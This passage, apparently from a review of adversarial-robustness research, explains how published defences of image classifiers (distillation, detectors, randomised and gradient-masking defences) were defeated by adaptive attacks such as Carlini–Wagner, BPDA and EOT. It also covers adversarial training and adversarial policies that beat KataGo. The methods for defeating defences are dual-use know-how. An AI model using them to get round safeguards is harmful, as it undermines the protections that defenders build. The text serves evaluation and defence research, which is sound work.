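$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The function f measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest logit among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. Logits do not saturate, so f still has a usable gradient on a distilled network.

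The constant κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the target label should have over the other labels before the attack stops trying to increase it. At κ = 0 the target label only has to score highest, while a larger κ produces an adversarial example that the network mislabels with high confidence. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing the target label. If c is too low, the attack fails to change the label, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works. They write the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.

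The choice of logits matters even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner compared two objectives with the same formula, one using logits and the other probabilities. On the hardest target label for each digit, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 18% of the time. They attributed the poor performance of some probability-based objectives to their slope, which could vary from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture to 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, too much for any single value of c to balance.

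*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that its attacks had a 100% success rate on both ordinary and distilled networks, under three distance metrics. The attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the size of the perturbations is more informative than the success rate. The average sizes below are for randomly chosen target labels.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
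|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances nearly doubled, but even there the ℓ∞ change was only about 6 levels out of 255. A test of the temperature was more damaging to the case for distillation. Raising T from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5% in the original evaluation, but with the new ℓ2 attack, the temperature had essentially no correlation with the distance to the adversarial examples (−0.05).

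They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on a distilled one. Nearly all of them fooled the distilled network when the confidence parameter κ was set to 40, although κ = 20 was enough for examples to transfer between two undefended networks.

Carlini and Wagner published their code and offered the attacks as a benchmark for future defences. They asked designers to test a new defence directly against a powerful attack, and to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it. The defenders conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that the original method "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant to address its failures.

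### Ten detectors and some combinations

Some researchers turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any, and evaded all ten. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. One detector, which used the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with older, simpler attacks. It caught 81% of those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

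An attacker who does know about the detector has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one. Suppose that the classifier has N labels and that the detector's output D is positive when it flags a picture. The merged network G keeps the classifier's logits for the N labels and adds one more, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = Z(x)_i \ \ (i \le N), \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j .$$

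If the detector flags the picture, the factor D + 1 is greater than 1 and the extra label has the highest score. Otherwise the classifier's usual label does. The attacker runs the existing attack on G and targets one of the ordinary labels, so any success fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one digit detector, the attack succeeded every time and raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to only 2.31.

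Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that was specific to the MNIST dataset. The outermost pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks changed them. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It ran each picture through the network 30 times and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. The merged-network attack failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's measure of variation, which was computed from probabilities and so again left no workable value for c. They then took several copies of the network,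 each with a different fixed set of parts switched off, and searched for one picture that all the copies would mislabel in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it required changes about five times as large as on an undefended network, but they were still invisible.

They called this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". The result also shows how an adaptive evaluation can go wrong, because a designer who had stopped after the first attack could have honestly reported that the detector catches 60% of adversarial examples made by someone who knows exactly how it works.

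*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested whether several weak defences are strong together. It combined three detectors and rejected a picture if any one of them flagged it. The merged-network attack still worked, and the average change to CIFAR-10 pictures rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors' weaknesses overlapped. Of the adversarial examples built to evade one detector, 96% also evaded a second, although transfer between other pairs was as low as 18%.

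They also broke feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions on a picture with its predictions on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. On CIFAR-10, evading the combined defence took an average change of 0.60, less than the 0.95 needed to beat colour reduction alone. A picture that gets similar wrong predictions on all three versions will usually beat colour reduction as well, so the 0.95 probably reflects a search that missed smaller changes rather than real protection.

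### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, designers routinely tested their defences against strong iterative attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined these defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They used the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that follows from how a defence is designed, and distinguished three kinds, each of which an attacker can overcome with a different technique.

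*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually does not change what it rounds to. The remedy is a differentiable stand-in, which the paper calls Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If g is a preprocessing step that returns nearly the same picture it received, the attacker runs the real g when computing the network's answer but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

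$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. When a defence changes the picture more, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles the real one. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a colour value of 0.66 into the code 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. The attackers replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, and the accuracy of a network defended only by this encoding fell from 50% to 0%. They used the smooth function only to compute the gradient. Using it to compute the network's answer as well made attacks on some defences far less effective, because the attacker was then fooling a different network from the real one.

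*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use randomness, for instance by resizing each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random size may be useless for the next. The attacker instead averages over many random draws t₁, …, tₙ, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

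The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as "computationally impossible". But averaging gradients over random choices reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an adversarial example had to fool it ten times out of ten. Averaging over ten draws also gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, another randomised defence.

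*Vanishing and exploding gradients* arise when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies the picture. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the closest picture that an image generator can produce and classifies that one instead. The gradient has to pass back through every step of the search, and on the way it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The remedy is a change of variable. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves its outputs alone:

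$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The attacker then searches over z and does not need to compute a gradient through g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator. Searching this way showed that adversarial examples exist among the pictures the generator can produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would fail to stop them. The real defence searched imperfectly and altered those pictures, so the attackers also had to use a differentiable stand-in, and that attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

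The paper also lists warning signs that a defence is masking gradients. Each is a result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- **An attack with no limit on distortion falls short of 100% success.** Such an attacker could replace the picture entirely.
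- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** A search with directions should do better than one without.
- **A much larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.

Designers of defences sometimes published these signs without recognising them. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported that, when combined with adversarial training, the encoding gave 80% accuracy against the paper's own white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network.

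To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
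| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
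| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, was attacked with half the budget used against the other CIFAR-10 defences. Where designers had combined a defence with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a marginal case because its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

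Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the attackers could not push the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed, though later attacks slightly lowered one defence's 47%. The other seven had passed some tests, but mostly against attacks that could not follow their gradients.

### The 2019 checklist

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a three-tier checklist for evaluating defences. They included each item because it would have revealed flaws in defences they knew had been broken.

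| Tier | Examples of what to do |
|---|---|
| Severe flaws, which can invalidate any claim | State a precise threat model; attack the whole defence adaptively; release code and trained models; report accuracy without an attack; plot attack success against the perturbation budget |
| Common pitfalls | Try an attack that needs no gradients and one that sees only labels; transfer examples from a very similar network; check that doubling the number of steps does not help |
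| Special cases | Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per picture; remove parts of the defence and attack what is left; use both targeted and untargeted attacks |

According to the guide, withstanding static attacks is necessary but far from sufficient. Researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work poorly against a new one. After building a defence, its designers should ask why known attacks might fail against it and try as hard as they can to break it.

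The request for code came from experience. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, and rebuilding defences for the ICLR study took five times as long as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues also warned against trusting the checklist too much, and its first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. They called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a worthless defence could satisfy all of them, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences known, did not.

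### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Designers took at least part of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to see whether the better tests had produced better defences. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, often to that of a network with no defence. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers, who acknowledged in twelve cases that the attacks worked.

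Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not give the failure rate of all defences published in those years. But they did not drop any after seeing the results, and all thirteen had passed peer review.

Their account of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows how such an attack develops. At each layer of the network, the defence keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

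$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } v,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A tiny change to the picture can alter which values the network keeps, so its output changes abruptly and its gradients become useless, as the designers intended. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, they claimed 13.1% accuracy for the defence alone and 50.0% for the defence combined with adversarial training.

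Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper for gaps. The defence's designers had assumed that if gradient attacks failed, black-box attacks would do no better. They had tested only one kind of black-box attack, transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which is often weak because two copies can differ greatly internally. They had also run their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats, and had not plotted accuracy against the size of the change to the input. Several of these gaps match items on the 2019 checklist.

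The first experiment ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. Plots of the loss near a few ordinary pictures then showed a jagged staircase, roughly flat for a very short distance before jumping to a new level. The gradient describes only the flat step the picture is on and gives no information about the jumps.

This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. The final attack added random noise to the picture 20,000 times and averaged the gradients. Leaving out a constant factor, it moved in the direction

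$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_i),\, y\big), \qquad M = 20{,}000,$$

where each δᵢ is a random perturbation of roughly the size of the budget. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% with adversarial training. The calculation takes about two million gradients per picture, but the threat model sets no limit on computing time. The defence had actually destroyed most of the robustness that adversarial training provides on its own.

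This attack mostly reused the 2018 method for defeating randomised defences, which averages gradients over random draws, but here the attacker supplied the randomness. Other attacks were even simpler. One defence appeared robust because its final step computed log(exp(*y*)). Mathematically, this step does nothing, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

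### From new techniques to faulty evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues noted that attackers in 2018 often had to develop new techniques to defeat a defence. By 2020, well-known tools were enough to defeat all thirteen defences they studied. The problem with the evaluations was therefore "methodological rather than technical," since the designers could have found the same attacks themselves.

The contrast is real but not absolute. The simplest form of the differentiable stand-in dates from 2013, and averaging over random transformations dates from 2017, both before the ICLR study applied them to defences. In 2016, a small correction to a standard attack defeated defensive distillation. By 2020, though, designers had a published set of tools, a list of warning signs and a long guide to using them, and their defences still failed.

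The arms-race standard can overstate an attack's contribution if it goes by the size of the drop in measured robust accuracy. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All lowered that figure from 50.0% to 0.16%, which was certainly informative about the network, but the drop was so large mainly because the earlier attacks had been so poor. A large drop can come from a much better attack or from a careless first evaluation, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

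Surviving the attack that beat the previous defence is also weak evidence that a new defence works, since an attack built around one flaw may have little chance against a different one. Tramèr and colleagues found that defence designers often took an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence and ran it without considering what the new defence required, which made it a static attack.

The Odds are Odd detects attacks by adding random noise to a picture and checking whether the network's logits shift more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its designers knew about the 2018 attacks on randomised defences, so they tested it against PGD combined with averaging over the noise. This attack rarely succeeded, which looked reassuring, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks under a budget of 8 levels.

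The attack's goal was the problem, because PGD pushes the network to be as confident as possible in the wrong label, and the detector flags unusually high confidence. Averaging over the noise didn't fix this. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the original until its logits matched that picture's. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

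Surviving known attacks is even weaker evidence that a defence works because designers choose which defences to submit. They know the published attacks and are unlikely to submit a defence that falls to one of them. Suppose a researcher tries ten worthless ideas, and a known attack has a 10% chance of failing against each by accident. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the researcher publishes only a survivor, readers see a defence that withstood a strong attack and cannot know about the ones that failed.

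Carlini (2020) described similar pressures in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the thirteen defences. Someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with an unpublishable negative result. Carlini did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Good evaluations are difficult and take time, and with 50 to 100 defences submitted to each major conference, some will reach reviewers who cannot spot a weak evaluation.

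Carlini had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved since 2018. Evaluations had improved, and by his count ten of the thirteen papers had made a real attempt to break their own defence. But the defences were failing in the same ways as before, often by making gradients hard to follow, and some papers that did this had argued at length that they did not. He was unsure whether defences themselves were improving, writing, "I don't think I actually have the answer." He suggested that conferences accept more papers with modest claims under narrow threat models, since those claiming strong results under every threat model were basically always wrong.

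Tramèr and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. Their evidence is that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. That rules out a universal attack, but not a program that tries many strategies and adjusts them as it goes. They were also writing in 2020, before AI systems could design and test attacks themselves.

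## What happens when defences are trained on earlier attacks

When a new attack defeats a defence, the obvious response is to run that attack on the training pictures and teach the network to label the results correctly. Adversarial training builds this step into training, and both of the defences whose claims survived the 2018 ICLR study were versions of it. But the next attacker can look for an attack that defeats the new defence. If the two sides keep taking turns, networks may become steadily more robust, or the same weaknesses may keep coming back.

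### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner step holds the network's parameters θ fixed and searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss L the most, as an attack does. The outer step holds those changes fixed and adjusts θ to lower the average loss, which is ordinary training on altered pictures. The formula does not specify an attack method. If the loss is small even for the worst δ in 𝒮, no allowed change can fool the network, whichever method the attacker uses.

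Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, they ran seven PGD steps against the current network, moving each colour value by 2 levels per step and keeping it within 8 levels of the original. They then adjusted θ slightly to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and ran a new attack on the next batch.

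It isn't obvious that this should work, because the worst δ changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small step in θ that lowers the loss at the worst δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Still, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

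The larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures with ordinary training, but only 87.3% when trained on PGD examples. Small networks sometimes learned nothing useful from PGD examples and gave every picture the same label.

### Training on one step or on many

Running several attack steps on every training picture is slow, so researchers have often used the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way overfitted to the one-step examples and had no robustness against PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to handle them and little else. With smaller budgets, the loss is often nearly linear around each picture, so one step finds much the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable substitute.

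The failure can be sudden. In what *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls "catastrophic overfitting", accuracy against PGD drops to 0% partway through training, even on the training pictures. In one run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, this happened around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped. Testing with only that attack would have made the network look more robust.

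*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking. The network changes so that its gradient no longer points towards adversarial examples, which defeats an attack that takes a single step along that gradient. Training produced this masking unintentionally because masking lowered the training loss, whereas k-Winners-Take-All disrupts gradients by design.

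Starting each attack from a random point can at least partly rescue one-step training, as can stopping training when accuracy against PGD drops on a small sample. But a random start is not always enough. In tests reported by *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a one-step method with a random start fell to 0% accuracy under attack after about 70 passes through the training data, while PGD training reached 53.3% on test pictures. A one-step method that learned where to start each attack reached 52.8% in a third of the time PGD training took. So the number of steps matters less than whether the training examples stay close to the strongest ones allowed by the perturbation budget.

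The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 46.8% under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. PGD examples made on a separately trained copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, while those made on an undefended network barely reduced it, to 86.0%.

### How far PGD can stand in for other attacks

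Mądry and colleagues had expected this. They conjectured that no attack that follows gradients can do much better than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, which often promises security only against attackers with limited computing power.

The claim that PGD can stand in for other gradient attacks is a conjecture about how attackers search, and it also depends on the network. PGD must be able to follow the network's gradients to a higher loss. It could not do that on networks using the k-Winners-Take-All defence, whose low robustness appeared only after attackers smoothed the gradients.

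The conjecture also covers only one set of allowed changes at a time. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported that the same network stayed quite accurate under large ℓ2 changes, but they measured this with PGD, so its true accuracy could be lower.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested networks trained with one distance measure against twelve types of attack. StAdv was by far the most damaging of the four types below. It shifts parts of a picture slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. ReColor alters the colours of the whole picture.

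| Attack | Accuracy after ℓ∞ training | Accuracy after ℓ2 training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| ReColor | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all twelve types for each picture | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Some protection does carry over to other attacks. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, found that adversarial training helped against attacks that insert a visible feature, such as a patch of coloured balls, into a picture. The ReColor results also show some protection, but an attacker who can choose among all twelve types fools the same networks almost every time. To stop StAdv as well, a defender has to train on it or find a method that generalises better.

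### When best replies go in circles

Suppose there are only two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops one attack but not the other. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Defence 2 | 20% | 80% |

If the defender uses Defence 1, the attacker's best reply is attack B. The defender then switches to Defence 2, the attacker goes back to attack A, and the defender returns to Defence 1. Each new defence has 80% accuracy against the latest attack, but only 20% after the attacker replies. Worst-case accuracy therefore never rises above 20%, however many times the cycle repeats.

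The defender can do better by choosing between the two defences at random for each picture, with equal probability. If the attacker cannot see the choice, accuracy is then 50% under either attack. If the attacker also chooses between attacks A and B with equal probability, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. Players who always give their best reply to the other side's last move never reach it.

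Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even when a single, fixed classifier would be the best answer, and even for a linear classifier. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the class labelled +1 and −0.01 in the class labelled −1, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.02.

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since higher values suggest class +1.
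2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. The averages are now −0.01 and 0.01, the wrong way round.
3. After training on these examples, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight.
4. The attacker now shifts in the opposite directions, which makes the averages 0.03 and −0.03.
5. After training on the new examples, the classifier goes back to a positive weight.

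If a feature has weight *w* and averages *y*μ in the class with label *y*, the most damaging shift within a budget ε is −*y*ε·sign(*w*). When ε exceeds |μ|, the attacker can push each class's average past zero, and a classifier that fits the shifted data has to reverse the sign of *w*.

The solution is to give the feature no weight. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes, so using it would not improve the classifier. Because the weight is zero, no shift has any effect, and the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues proved that their game always has an equilibrium, and that the classifier is the same in every equilibrium and gives all such features zero weight.

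They also showed how to find that classifier directly. Because the most damaging shift has a known formula, a defender can put the attacker's reply into the objective before choosing the weights:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\Big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The last term discourages large weights. Inside the brackets, each unit of weight on the example's feature brings an average benefit of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.02, so the feature is not worth using.

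Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features of this kind and one strong feature. The strong feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the attacker could not reverse it. Alternating replies produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy, while the direct method produced one with 70% on both. These robust accuracies are exact because, for a linear classifier, one can calculate whether any attack can succeed.

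On a simple task with real digits, telling 0 from 1, the gap between the two methods depended on how many training steps the classifier took before the attacker responded. With one step per round, the methods were about equally robust. The alternating method's robust accuracy dropped by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three.

That fits Danskin's theorem, which justifies only small changes to the model between attacks. PGD training also makes small changes, so cycling won't necessarily ruin it. The changes between research papers tend to be much larger, because designers often finish a whole defence before anyone attacks it. The proof that alternating replies can cycle covers only linear classifiers whose features are independent within each class, and it doesn't show how often cycling happens.

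### Training on a sequence of attacks

Dai and colleagues studied what happens when a defender keeps updating a network as new types of attack appear. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn. One defender trained only on the newest attack each time. The last column gives accuracy under the worst of the four attacks for each picture.

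| Newest attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Every update worked against the attack that prompted it. But the network soon lost most of the robustness it had gained against StAdv, and three updates raised its worst-case accuracy by barely one percentage point.

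The defender avoided forgetting earlier attacks by training on whichever known attack was worst for each picture. Accuracy against StAdv stayed above 56%, and worst-case accuracy reached 36.0%. The final update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.1 because the defender had to run every known attack.

To reduce that cost, Dai and colleagues looked for a property that would help against several attacks at once. Let h(x) be the network's logits, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the sets of pictures that two attacks can make from x. They proved that, with high probability, the average losses L₁ and L₂ under the two attacks satisfy

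$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M \operatorname*{mean}_x \Big( \max_{x' \in C_1(x)} \|h(x')-h(x)\|_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x)} \|h(x')-h(x)\|_2 \Big) + D .$$

M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, a network that resists one cannot do much worse against the other. Dai and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that grows with how far an attack moves the logits.

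This penalty raised the accuracy against StAdv of a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks from 2.1% to 48.2%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than two points. Dai and colleagues then combined the penalty with updates that sampled from all the known attacks, favouring those that caused the most errors. After the whole sequence, which took about 27 hours of training, worst-case accuracy was 34.9%. Training from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4%.

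These results show that a defender can train a network on new attacks without weakening its defence against old ones. They cannot show how well the final network would resist a fifth attack designed to beat it. Researchers have run that kind of test in the board game Go.

### Repeated rounds in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversary*, a program designed only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query without access to its weights. The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs far weaker than KataGo can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a circular group of stones and then capturing the group, a strategy that human experts can copy.

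Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences to see whether this weakness could be fixed. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are very strong, an opponent has few legal moves to choose from, and novices can easily learn to defend against the circular trick.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack. This worked against the original adversary. According to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network released in May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The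 third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

New adversaries beat all three. Their win rates depend heavily on how much the defended program searches before each move, measured in *visits*. At 512 visits, the December 2023 network is already well above human level.

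| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted circular attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |
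| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the circular attack, differing in details such as the size of the group and the stones inside it. People find every version about equally easy to handle, so KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general idea.

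More search made the adapted circular attack on the December 2023 network less effective, but *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that the attack still won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from that attack and the gift attack to the training data, and Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that beat the May 2024 network.

The vision transformer's failure suggests that the weakness is not due to convolution alone. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolutional networks might judge local patterns in a way that fails for large circular groups, but the transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never played against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a mixture of the two designs against the original adversary, so the attack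 was static. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixture as more robust but still vulnerable.

Nobody seems to have published a test of later Go programs against newly trained adversaries. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a livestream remark by the champion Ke Jie that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" with messy moves (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). This sounds like the same weakness, but a livestream remark is weak evidence about any current program.

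### Telling progress from a cycle

If a series of defences is making progress, the later ones should still stop the earlier attacks. Later defences fail to do this in the two-by-two game, as did the CIFAR-10 network that Dai and colleagues trained only on the newest attack. In the nine rounds of Go, however, each new version of KataGo playing with at least 16 visits per move usually beat every earlier adversary, because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. The rounds did not form a simple cycle, since the final version beat the first eight adversaries.

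A second sign of progress is that each new attack is harder to find than the last. Resistance to old attacks is not enough, because a defender could learn to block a hundred attacks one by one and still leave the next one as easy to find as the first.

On this measure, nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched deeply, but not when it searched less. The separately trained adversary won over 60% of games against the final version at 256 visits after about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The original adversary had needed more computing than that to start beating undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary was still winning only 4% of games when its progress stalled after about 1,400 days, whereas the original had quickly become effective at high visits.

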